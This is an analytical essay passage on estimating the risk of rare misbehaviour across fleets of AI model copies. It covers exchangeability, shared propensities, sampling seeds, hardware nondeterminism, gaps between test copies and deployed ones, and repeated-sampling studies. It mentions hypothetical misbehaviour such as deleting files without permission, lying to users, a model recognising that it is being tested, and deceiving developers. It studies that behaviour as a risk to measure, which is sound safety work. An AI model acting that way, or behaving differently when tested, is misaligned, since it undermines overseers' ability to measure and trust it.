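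Now suppose we replace the urn with a bent coin whose chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of two heads and then a tail is the average of θ²(1 − θ), which is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12 again. The two processes give every possible series the same probability, so no number of outcomes from a single urn or a single coin could show which process produced them.

In the urn, θ is the limit that the fraction of red balls always settles to. Given θ, the draws are independent, as the theorem requires. The early draws create this limit. It isn't a property of the urn at the start, when every such urn holds one ball of each colour. If ten people each start an urn, they will end up with ten different fractions, whereas ten people who toss the same bent coin for long enough will all get nearly the same fraction of heads.

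The beta distribution used for the 1,000-copy fleet in the previous section corresponds to an urn that starts with 1 red ball and 999 white ones. After each draw, the ball is returned along with 100 more of the same colour. Copies could follow this pattern if they ran one after another and read a shared log of what earlier copies did, so that each case of misbehaviour made imitation more likely. If the first copy misbehaves, the chance that the second does rises from 0.1% to 101/1,100, or 9.2%. Independent copies with an unknown propensity give the same 9.2%, and in both cases the chance of at least one case of misbehaviour among 1,000 copies is 4.6%.

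These two fleets need different remedies. If the misbehavior comes from the weights, isolating the copies doesn't help, and the company has to retrain the model or restrict what it can do. If the misbehavior spreads through the log, removing the log leaves 1,000 independent copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving. A mass failure then becomes practically impossible, although the chance that at least one copy misbehaves rises to 63.2%.

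An assessor therefore cannot conclude from exchangeability, or from a good fit to a mixture, that copies do not influence one another or that θ is in the weights. Finding out requires intervening in the process. Adding a red ball to the starting urn by hand raises the chance of red on the next draw to 2/3, whereas turning a bent coin heads up by hand does not affect the next toss, although seeing it land heads is evidence about the coin. The equivalent intervention for a fleet would be planting a case of misbehaviour in the log, and experiments that run several copies together can measure such influence directly.

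### One model gives one draw from μ

Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, warn against reading the formula in de Finetti's theorem literally, as a process that picks θ at random from μ and then generates the outcomes. When we draw with replacement from an urn whose make-up we don't know, the make-up is already fixed, and μ describes our ignorance of it.

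The same goes for a trained model. On the view that its propensity is real, it has one θ for a given mixture of work, and the spread of μ expresses how unsure the assessor is about that number, not how much the copies vary. If μ gives a 1 in 100 chance to a propensity of 10% and otherwise puts it at zero, the chance of at least one case among 1,000 copies is 1.0%. If instead each copy separately has a 1 in 100 chance of being a bad copy that misbehaves 10% of the time, the fleet is the independent one, and the chance is 63.2%.

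Testing can measure θ very precisely. If a model misbehaves 1,000 times in a million independent test episodes, its propensity under the test conditions is 0.1%, give or take about 0.003 percentage points. But all million episodes share a single draw of θ from μ, so they are very weak evidence about how often training produces bad models.

Suppose an assessor thinks two accounts of a company's training equally likely. On the first, 1 in 100 of its models has a propensity of 10% and the rest have none. On the second, half of them have that propensity. Before any tests, the next model has a 25.5% chance of having it. The company then tests one model until nobody doubts it is clean. Since 99% of models would be clean on the first account and 50% on the second, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of about two, and further episodes with that model cannot shift them more. The next model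 still has about a 17% chance of having the propensity. After seven clean models the chance is about 1.4%, if the company made all of them in the same way. Companies change their methods from one model to the next, so even seven models may provide less evidence than this.

The number of episodes needed per model depends on what the assessor wants to know. A single episode from each of a million models would reveal the average of μ but not its spread, because the chance that a single episode goes wrong depends only on the average. Two episodes from each would show how often both go wrong, which gives the average of θ² and hence the variance. Estimating finer features of μ takes more episodes per model.

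Since a company trains few models, μ has to come largely from judgement, and two competent assessors may choose differently. Bayesians usually reply that people with different starting opinions converge as they see the same data. In Schwarz's example, one scientist puts the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and another puts it at 42 years. Only very strange starting opinions would let the second scientist keep that view after observing the decays.

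Convergence helps much less with misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen. Suppose one assessor starts with every θ equally likely and another starts with the beta distribution from the previous section, which favours tiny propensities. After 1,000 clean episodes, the first puts the next copy's chance of misbehaving at about 0.1% and the second at about 0.001%. After a million clean episodes, both estimates are far smaller, but the first is still about 100 times the second. If the company then runs as many new copies as it tested, the first assessor puts the chance of at least one case at 50% and the second at 0.7%. These two percentages stay practically the same for larger tests, as long as the number of new copies grows in proportion.

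### Whether beliefs about a fleet should be exchangeable

All this assumes that the assessor's beliefs are exchangeable. In the blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz doubts that a rational person's beliefs would be. Suppose the first twenty outcomes of some unfamiliar process are HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. He thinks the next is more likely to be H, because the process may well alternate. After THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also has ten of each, the next could as easily be H or T. Exchangeability requires the same forecast in both cases.

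Even a slight suspicion that order matters makes a person's beliefs non-exchangeable. Someone might think every θ equally likely but give a one in a million chance to strict alternation starting with H. Averaged over θ, independent tosses would produce twenty outcomes alternating in this way with a probability of only about 1 in 3.9 million. After seeing them, the person should think strict alternation about four times as likely as independent tosses, and put the probability that the next toss is H at about 90%. Someone with exchangeable beliefs and no prior leaning towards either side would say 50%, and would still say 50% after a million alternating outcomes, because their beliefs give no weight to the possibility that order matters.

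So an assessor who wants the evidence to be able to overturn exchangeability must give some weight to its being false, which means the assessor's beliefs are not exactly exchangeable. For a fleet, clustering is a more likely worry than alternation. An assessor with exchangeable beliefs would treat ten cases of misbehaviour in a row among 10,000 episodes as the same evidence as ten scattered cases, even though the run suggests that something happened to those copies, such as a faulty tool or a page that all of them read, while the scattered cases suggest a low background rate.

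One reply is to assume less symmetry. An assessor's beliefs are Markov exchangeable if two series get the same probability whenever they start with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of step (H to H, H to T, T to H and T to T). Diaconis and Freedman proved that such a series, if it keeps returning to its starting value, is a mixture of Markov chains, processes in which the chance of the next outcome depends on the present one. Two unknown numbers then replace θ, the chance of misbehaviour after a clean episode and the chance after a bad one. If we start with every value of both numbers equally likely, the next outcome in the alternating series is 91% likely to be H, because H followed T all nine times. For the irregular series the figure is 64%, because T was followed by H six times and by T three times.

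This handles alternation, but not a pattern such as HHTHHTHHT, in which an H is sometimes followed by H and sometimes by T. A chain in which each outcome depends on the last two can handle that pattern, but it has four unknown numbers, and one that depends on the last ten has 1,024. A reasonable person also suspects patterns with no fixed memory length, such as an H at every prime-numbered position. Schwarz concludes that a rational person's full set of beliefs has no interesting symmetry.

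Schwarz's own repair is to divide the beliefs in two. One part covers a finite list of patterned series, and the other covers everything else. If the only serious alternative to a pattern is a stable chance process, the second part is a mixture of independent draws, as in de Finetti's formula. Strictly, this part isn't exchangeable, since it leaves out the patterned series, but a stable chance process would almost never produce one of those forever. For a fleet, the list must not include the series in which no copy ever misbehaves, because a propensity of zero produces exactly that series. To allow for memory, Schwarz adds a Markov part and keeps independence as a separate hypothesis, because independence would otherwise get a probability of zero. It seems that a careful assessor would do much the same anyway, keeping the shared propensity as the leading hypothesis among a few others.

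Fortini and Petrone discuss a weaker condition that allows influence to change over time. It requires only that, at every stage, the forecast for the next outcome is also the forecast for each later one. The forecasts and the observed frequencies then converge to the same limit, and the outcomes behave more and more like an exchangeable series. For example, suppose we add one ball to Pólya's urn after the first draw and two after the second. White, red, red now has probability 1/10 and red, red, white has probability 1/15, so the draws are not exchangeable, but the condition still holds. The condition fails for alternation, where the forecasts for the next outcome and the one after it are opposites.

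Schwarz's last reply appeals to the limits of human minds. Fifty tosses have 2^50 possible results, more than a quadrillion, and no brain could store a separate probability for each. A beta distribution needs only two numbers, and updating it after each toss means adding 1 to one of them. He suggests that people store their beliefs in roughly this form, which would explain why exchangeability comes so naturally to them. This is a rather weak defence of assuming exchangeability for a fleet, because an assessor with a computer can easily look for clusters and trends as well.

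The assessor can also create exchangeability by numbering the copies in random order. Every arrangement of the outcomes is then equally likely, even if the copies influenced one another. But this makes only a finite list exchangeable, and a finite list need not have a shared propensity. Shuffling also destroys any evidence in the original order, such as a cluster of cases, so the assessor should examine that order first.

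## Which differences between copies break the symmetry

Whether the copies in a fleet are exchangeable depends on how the company runs them. In the simplest arrangement, many copies share the same weights and context, and each draws its own random numbers. Real fleets are more complicated, and some of the complications affect exchangeability much more than others.

### How a copy draws its answer

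A language model draws each fragment of text, or token, from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a score for every token, and the software converts the scores into the probabilities that govern the draw. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out.

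*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1. It denies the request about 0.08% of the time at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2. If denying the request counted as misbehaviour, the same weights in the same context would be about 100 times as likely to misbehave at temperature 2 as at temperature 0.5.

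To choose a token, the software divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. It then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose segment contains it. The seed is the starting value for generating these numbers.

If every copy has the same weights, context and temperature but its own seed, the outcomes are independent because nothing that happens in one copy enters the computation of another. An assessor who could work out the propensity θ from the weights would multiply the copies' probabilities together. One who couldn't would average that product over the possible values of θ. This average is de Finetti's formula, but the assessor derived it by describing the software and didn't need the theorem. The theorem is useful when the assessor can't describe the process so fully, for instance because they don't know what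 the copies are reading. It gives the formula if they have no reason to treat any copy differently from any other and the company could always add more copies.

### Copies that share a draw

The assumption that copies have separate seeds can fail. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies with the same weights, context and seed produce identical text if the arithmetic is exactly reproducible. The copies choose the same first token, so their contexts still match when they choose the second, and the same holds for every later token.

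Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving in some context, and a company gives 1,000 copies that context and, by accident, the same seed. Either all the copies will misbehave or none will. They are still exchangeable, but their shared propensity to misbehave is either 0 or 1, depending on the seed. Even someone who understood the weights perfectly would not know which without knowing the seed.

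A change to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, set the default seed to 0, so the first few outputs can be the same each time a user starts the program without choosing a seed. An assessor who restarted the program before every test episode might count one answer many times.

Watermarking can have a similar effect. Some schemes for marking AI-written text replace the random numbers with numbers calculated from a secret key. According to *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), if the series of numbers is fixed, the model gives the same text for the same prompt every time. Other schemes recalculate the numbers from the preceding few tokens, so two answers that share a stretch of wording may also continue the same way. A scheme can avoid this by recording the stretches it has already used. But *SOLO* (2026), a paper on watermarking under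 repeated sampling, notes that the widely known scheme SynthID-Text keeps this record only within a single response, because a longer record makes the watermark harder to detect.

Companies can also save money by reusing an answer instead of running the model again. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* describes a service that stores an answer and returns it to later users who ask a similar question, which suits IT help desks and product FAQs. If 1,000 users receive one stored answer, the model has made only one draw, and any lie in that answer reaches all 1,000 users.

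### Hardware and routing

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so copies with the same context should write the same text whatever their seeds. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large version of Qwen3, an open-weight model. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

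The answers differed because of rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it rounds the sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on how many requests there are, which depends on how busy it is. Rewriting the software to use the same order regardless of the load made all 1,000 answers identical. Many companies will probably accept the variation, because the new software took 42 seconds for a job that the standard version finished in 26.

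Rounding also matters above temperature 0, because it shifts the token probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models 50 times on each prompt, alongside varying numbers of other requests, and recorded how far the probabilities of the leading tokens moved. About 90% moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5 percentage points. Middling probabilities moved the most, and those close to 0 or 1 barely moved.

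Even small changes in probability can matter for rare misbehaviour, because the underlying scores shifted by similar amounts at every probability. If rounding raised a token's score by 0.1, a 50% probability would become 52.5%, and a 0.1% probability would become 0.11%. The second change is tiny in absolute terms, but it makes the rare event about a tenth more likely. An assessor has no reason to expect the shifts to favour one copy over another, so batching leaves the copies exchangeable. At most, it adds a weak common influence on copies that run at the same busy time.

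Differences between machines can be larger. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the batch size and the number and type of graphics chips. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 such configurations, even at temperature 0. The contest has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers are enough to produce that gap. According to its *Reproducibility* page, vLLM guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, and only with special settings.

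Faults can separate copies much more sharply than rounding does. In 2024 a member of Anthropic's staff had assured users that Claude ran on identical servers with identical software. By 2025 the company was using three hardware platforms, and McAllister (2025), in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September of that year:

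- The routing system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer contexts. About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went astray at first, but after a change in how the company spread its load, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- A configuration error on some of Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
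- A change to the token-selection software triggered a hidden compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Misrouting affected some customers much more than others. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, its follow-ups probably did too. An assessor who scored individual messages would therefore find bad ones bunched in the same conversations.

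Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public notice about these incidents, said that the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may have been true of the whole month, but it would have been a poor forecast for someone using the model on 31 August. The faults reduced the quality of answers, and neither account says that they made Claude deceptive or destructive. But they show that copies of one model can run under quite different conditions for weeks without the company noticing.

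### Would swapping two labels change anything?

An assessor can test for exchangeability one pair at a time, by imagining swapping the labels of two copies and checking whether any probability changes. The check must cover joint probabilities, such as the chance that copies 17 and 50 both misbehave, as well as each copy's own chance. Barber and colleagues note that checking every pair is enough, because any reordering of a fleet is a series of such swaps.

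**System prompts and tools.** If misbehaviour means deleting files without permission, a copy with no access to files cannot misbehave, so swapping it with a coding agent changes the probabilities drastically. Smaller differences can also matter. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in the final answer. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers later tested the prompt by removing one line at a time, found that the new line caused a 3% drop on one evaluation, and withdrew it. That evaluation measured ability, not misbehaviour, but the result shows that an apparently harmless instruction can affect behaviour it doesn't mention.

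These changes to Claude Code did not affect Anthropic's API, which developers use to build their own products, so an API copy and a Claude Code copy with identical weights were working under different conditions. Copies can also serve different users. A security firm's employees will ask for attack code much more often than schoolchildren doing homework. If the assessor knows which copy serves which group, the two copies have different probabilities of writing an attack and are therefore not exchangeable.

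Memory can break the symmetry between copies. Copies that keep notes from earlier conversations read different things from copies that start afresh. Two copies that read the same notes are also more alike than two that read different ones, even if every copy has the same chance of misbehaving. Software bugs can create such differences by accident. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, a bug in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. An assessor who knew which sessions had been idle would have expected them to behave differently from the rest.

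Copies can differ because they run at different times. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, and on 7 April it reversed the decision. Copies from before and after 4 March ran on the same weights but usually reasoned for different lengths of time. A new version of the model is a bigger change, since its weights are different and its propensity may be too.

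**Communication.** Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of misbehaving. Copies 1 and 2 exchange messages and always do the same thing, while copy 3 acts independently. The chance that copies 1 and 2 both misbehave is 1%, and the chance that copies 1 and 3 both do is 0.01%. Swapping the labels of copies 2 and 3 exchanges these two probabilities, so the fleet is not exchangeable even though every copy has the same individual rate. If all the copies exchange messages on equal terms, the fleet is exchangeable, but it still may not have a shared propensity, because a team of fixed size may not be extendible. A team with a leader that instructs the others is not exchangeable, because the leader's misbehaviour probably has more influence on the rest.

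**Test copies and deployed copies.** This comparison is the most important one for safety, because assessors usually learn about θ from test copies and then make forecasts about deployed ones. Tests tend to have shorter contexts and artificial tools, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. In the Claude Code episode, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems that customers reported. Some staff were using a different build from the public one, and the company promised to move more of them to the public build. After the faults of 2025, it had also promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Both measures make test copies more nearly swappable with deployed ones, although customers' files and requests still differ from testers'.

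### What the assessor knows

The test concerns the assessor's probabilities, so a difference between copies that the assessor doesn't know about cannot break the symmetry. A real fleet can therefore pass the test even though no two copies read exactly the same thing.

Suppose chat copies of a model misbehave in 1 in 100,000 episodes, and agents with tools misbehave in 1 in 1,000. If 90% of the fleet's episodes are chat, an assessor who doesn't know which copy is which gives each the same chance of misbehaving:

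0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

Swapping the labels of two copies does not change this assessor's probabilities until the assessor learns which copies are agents. Learning that copy 17 is an agent and copy 402 is a chat copy breaks the symmetry, because it raises copy 17's chance of misbehaving to 0.001 and lowers copy 402's to 0.00001. Conversely, if a copy of unknown type misbehaves, there is a 92% chance that it is an agent.

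Ignorance of the copies' contexts is safest as a basis for exchangeability when the company assigns those contexts at random. If each copy independently gets context c with probability q(c) and then misbehaves with probability θ(c), every copy has the same overall propensity, the sum of q(c)θ(c) over all contexts. For anyone who knows that sum, the copies' outcomes are independent, however much the contexts differ. A fixed quota makes them slightly dependent. If exactly 100 of 1,000 copies are agents, learning that one copy is an agent makes it a little less likely that the next one is. In this example, the resulting correlation between two copies' outcomes is negative and smaller than one in a million in magnitude.

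The risk from a fleet of copies depends heavily on whether the copies get their unseen contexts separately or together. If each copy separately has a 1 in 100 chance of receiving a faulty system prompt, the copies are independent. If instead there is a 1 in 100 chance that the company gave the prompt to the whole fleet, the copies share an unknown propensity, so they are less likely to produce any misbehaviour but more likely to produce a lot of it. Both fleets are exchangeable to an assessor who cannot see the prompts, and both have the same average rate of misbehaviour. To estimate a fleet's risk, the assessor therefore needs some idea of whether contexts vary between copies or between whole fleets.

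Two assessors can therefore disagree about whether a fleet is exchangeable without either being wrong. An outside evaluator who receives only a list of scores may reasonably treat them as exchangeable, but the company should not, because its logs show the surface, system prompt, date and server for each copy.

### The same weights with a different mix of work

Ignoring the surfaces does little harm as long as the mix stays the same. Suppose an assessor observes a million episodes from the fleet that is 90% chat and finds 109 cases of misbehaviour, exactly the expected number. Treating the episodes as exchangeable, the assessor forecasts between about 88 and 130 cases in the next million. But the company has meanwhile sold a lot of agents, and the new fleet is 90% agents and 10% chat. Its average rate is

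0.1 × 0.00001 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.000901

so about 901 cases occur, more than eight times as many as before, with the same weights. Collecting more data from the old fleet would only have made the assessor more confident in the wrong forecast.

| Fleet | Average rate | Expected cases in 10,000 episodes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chat, 10% agents | 0.000109 | 1.09 | 66% |
| 10% chat, 90% agents | 0.000901 | 9.01 | 99.99% |

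An assessor who had recorded the surface of each episode could have made the right forecast by estimating a rate for each surface and weighting the rates by the new mix of chat and agent episodes. The old fleet's million episodes would contain about 100 cases from 100,000 agent episodes and about nine from 900,000 chat episodes. The 100 agent cases are enough to estimate the agents' rate to within about 20%. The chat rate would be much less certain, but the new forecast depends mostly on the agents' rate.

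### Exchangeable within groups

An assessor who knows the surfaces can assume partial exchangeability, which means that copies can swap labels within a surface but not between surfaces. De Finetti himself proposed this weaker condition in the 1930s. If the company could add any number of copies to each surface, the probability of a pattern of outcomes is

P = ∫ ∏ₖ θₖ^(sₖ) (1 − θₖ)^(nₖ − sₖ) dμ(θ₁, …, θ_K)

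where surface k has nₖ copies, of which sₖ misbehave, and ∏ₖ multiplies over the K surfaces. Each surface now has its own shared propensity, and μ is a distribution over whole sets of propensities. It therefore includes the assessor's opinion about how the propensities are related. If chat copies turn out to be worse than expected, μ determines how much worse the agents are likely to be.

Because all the surfaces run on the same weights, it is natural to split this uncertainty into two levels. Let φ stand for whatever training left in the weights that matters for misbehaviour. All the copies share it. Given φ, each surface has its own propensity, which also depends on things that only its own copies share, such as a system prompt and a set of tools:

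P = ∫ [ ∏ₖ ∫ θₖ^(sₖ) (1 − θₖ)^(nₖ − sₖ) dνₖ(θₖ | φ) ] dμ(φ)

Here νₖ is the distribution of the propensity on surface k given φ, and μ is now a distribution over φ. If φ can be arbitrarily complicated, any opinion about the surfaces fits this formula, so the formula doesn't constrain the assessor's opinions until they assume something specific about φ.

For example, suppose training may have left a tendency that makes chat copies misbehave in 1 in 10,000 episodes and agents in 1 in 100, and that copies without the tendency never misbehave. Here are three opinions that give the same average rates as before, 1 in 100,000 for chat and 1 in 1,000 for agents:

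| Opinion about the tendency | Agents' rate after one case in chat | Chat rate after a very long clean run of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each surface separately has a 10% chance of it | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% chance it is in the weights; if so, each surface separately has a 50% chance of showing it | 0.5% | 1 in 180,000 |
| 10% chance it is in the weights; if so, both surfaces show it | 1% | practically zero |

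Under the first opinion, tests of one surface provide no evidence about the other, while under the third they are as informative as the model's rates allow. The second is probably closest to what most people believe about real models, and under it even unlimited clean testing of agents cuts the estimated chat rate by less than half. The assessor cannot determine which row is right from one surface's data. That requires data from several surfaces, and preferably several models, to see whether surfaces tend to go wrong together.

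Misbehaviour by copies on different surfaces can be negatively correlated, which is impossible for copies on the same surface if the company could keep adding copies there without limit. If a company has one safety team and the assessor doesn't know whether it worked on chat or on the agents, misbehaviour in chat is evidence that the team worked on the agents, which makes misbehaviour by the agents less likely.

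Deciding what the groups are is harder. Surface, system prompt, user population, month and hardware could easily divide a fleet into thousands of groups, most of them with too few episodes to estimate a rare event. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, tried to find the groups automatically. They took four sets of prompts designed to provoke unwanted behaviour, sampled two small models 25 times on each set, and clustered the prompts with a program that measures similarity of meaning. They gave each cluster its own success probability and treated the number of clusters as unknown. This method predicted held-out results with errors 4% to 73% smaller than those of simpler methods. It also implied that counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

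Their model has a group level but no quantity that all the clusters share, so it treats the clusters as independent of one another. That is reasonable for estimating an average benchmark score. For a fleet, it would mean that widespread misbehaviour in ten clusters gave no reason to worry about the eleventh, which is hard to believe when all the copies have the same weights. The choice of clusters is also uncertain. On one set of prompts, hand-labelled groups predicted slightly worse than automatic ones, which suggests that the boundaries between groups are not always sharp.

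### When the ratio between copies is known

Partial exchangeability lets the agents' propensity bear any relation to the chat propensity. Sometimes the assessor knows more than that. If agents always have about 100 times the odds of misbehaving that chat copies have, one unknown number is enough for both surfaces. Barber and colleagues study this situation under the name weighted exchangeability. For yes/no outcomes, copy i has a known weight wᵢ, and the probability of a pattern is the product of the weights of the copies that misbehave, multiplied by a function that doesn't change when the labels are shuffled. Where a version of de Finetti's theorem holds, there is a shared baseline θ, and copy i misbehaves with odds

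wᵢ × θ/(1 − θ)

Giving chat copies a weight of 1 and agents a weight of 100 describes the example almost exactly. When θ is small, one clean agent episode lowers the assessor's estimate of it about as much as 100 clean chat episodes do, because an agent had about 100 times as many chances to go wrong. An assessor looking for reassurance should therefore spend most of the testing budget on agents. A case of misbehaviour is about equally strong evidence from a chat copy or an agent, so the assessor should take a single bad chat episode just as seriously as a bad agent episode.

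The theorem does not hold for every set of weights. For yes/no outcomes, Barber and colleagues give a condition that they credit to Steffen Lauritzen. For each copy, divide the smaller of wᵢ and 1 by the larger. The theorem holds if and only if these fractions add up to infinity over an endless list of copies. In a fleet with two surfaces, every copy contributes at least 1/100, so the sum is infinite and the theorem holds. It fails if the first copy has weight 1/2 and each new copy has half the weight of the one before, because the fractions then add up to only 1. The outcomes could then follow a rule that exactly one copy ever misbehaves, with a 1/2 chance that it is the first copy, 1/4 that it is the second, and so on. Independent draws around a shared baseline could not guarantee exactly one case. A company would face this example only if it halved the odds of misbehaviour with every new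 copy, forever.

Knowing the weights is a bigger practical problem. An assessor could estimate the ratio between agents and chat copies from an earlier model, but the new model may have learned to behave well in conversation without becoming safer with tools. The ratio would then be higher than before, and clean chat tests would make the agents look safer than they are. Partial exchangeability avoids this error by leaving the ratio uncertain, but it requires evidence from both surfaces.

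## Experiments that sample one model many times

An assessor can measure a model's propensity in one context by running the model in it many times with different random seeds and counting the episodes that go wrong. If copies receive their contexts at random, the shared propensity θ is the average of these single-context rates, weighted by how often each context comes up. Researchers have run several experiments of this kind, with copies that ran one at a time and could not influence one another. Any similarity between the outcomes therefore came from the weights or from what the copies read.

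### Repeated runs of one prompt

Copies that answer the same prompt tend to agree, even when they are wrong. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, for a total of 52,500 judgements. On the 150 items where about half the answers were correct, the correlation between two judgements of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten judgements with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones, so these were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, so collecting more would barely have helped.

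The random draws behind the ten judgements were unrelated. The judgements were correlated because the models were much more likely to accept some items than others, and an assessor who doesn't know the rate for an item learns about it from every judgement. A common statistical model instead assumes that judgements are independent once we know whether the answer was correct. Zhang and Martinez found that this model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value implied by human labels in all 42 of their settings. When they gave every item its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, the intervals contained that value about 90% of the time on the same 150 items. So the judgements are independent once we know the rate for the particular prompt, and knowing the right answer is not enough.

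Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use one rate per prompt for any behaviour that a judge can score as 0 or 1. They give each rate a beta distribution and update it after every run. From these distributions they can estimate how bad the worst prompt is, or how many prompts exceed some limit. Their method also chooses the next prompt to run, picking the one whose result should reduce the uncertainty most. This reduced the number of runs by 43% to 44% on two tests of agents. It brought little benefit on 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, because the model handled nearly all of them the same way.

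Their method treats the rates for different prompts as unrelated. For a whole fleet, it therefore has the same weakness as the cluster model of Llewellyn and colleagues, which has no quantity that all the clusters share.

### Bias and variance in a model's errors

Knowing how often a model fails on a question does not settle whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by dividing a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average:

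error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every run makes the same mistake, and 1 if the answers vary but their average is right. They wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, as in an industrial accident.

Researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The questions came from science and general knowledge exams, a software repair benchmark, and a set on topics such as the model's willingness to let people switch it off. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

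The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's runs into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter but more incoherent. This still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A long argument may be able to reach more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it.

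Model size had no uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second result was less clear. Averaging the answers from several runs of o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs but left the bias unchanged. Similarly, adding copies to a fleet averages out their separate random draws but not the propensity they share.

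For misbehaviour scored 0 or 1, squared error makes the measure very simple. Suppose a copy misbehaves with probability p in some context, and the intended score is 0. The squared error is 1 if the copy misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, so on average it is p. The average score is also p, so bias² is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). Therefore

error-incoherence = p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p

A failure that occurs in 1 episode in 1,000 has an incoherence of 99.9%, whether the copy made a careless slip or carried out a careful plan over hundreds of steps.

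The appendix to *The Hot Mess of AI* includes a squared-error version, the Brier score, which gives exactly 1 − p for a choice between two answers. The main results use a different version. There the error is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, the average is a geometric one, and a tiny constant of 10⁻¹² keeps the logarithm of zero out of the calculation. Applying those rules to runs that each end in one of two answers gives these values:

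| Probability of failure p | Incoherence under squared error | Incoherence under the main measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 25% | 75% | practically 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 75% | 25% | 33% |
| 96% | 4% | 4% |

So the main measure is even less discriminating for rare failures, because it attributes almost all of the error to variance whenever the model fails less than half the time. The values would differ for the frontier models in the main results, which stated a probability for every option instead of picking one.

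Over a set of questions, one minus the squared-error incoherence equals Σp²/Σp, where p is the chance that a copy fails a given question. This ratio is the chance that a second copy fails on a question where a first copy has failed, so low incoherence means that copies given the same task tend to fail together. The ratio doesn't measure how often failures happen, which an assessor of a fleet also needs to know.

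*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* strongly criticizes *The Hot Mess of AI*, arguing that its technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent, which should reassure nobody, and a rock would be perfectly coherent. The critique adds that incoherence fell or stayed the same as model size increased in most of the experiments, and that the framing practically assumes that models do not deliberately deceive their developers. It also argues that small models may have a large bias because they lack ability rather than because they have a bad goal.

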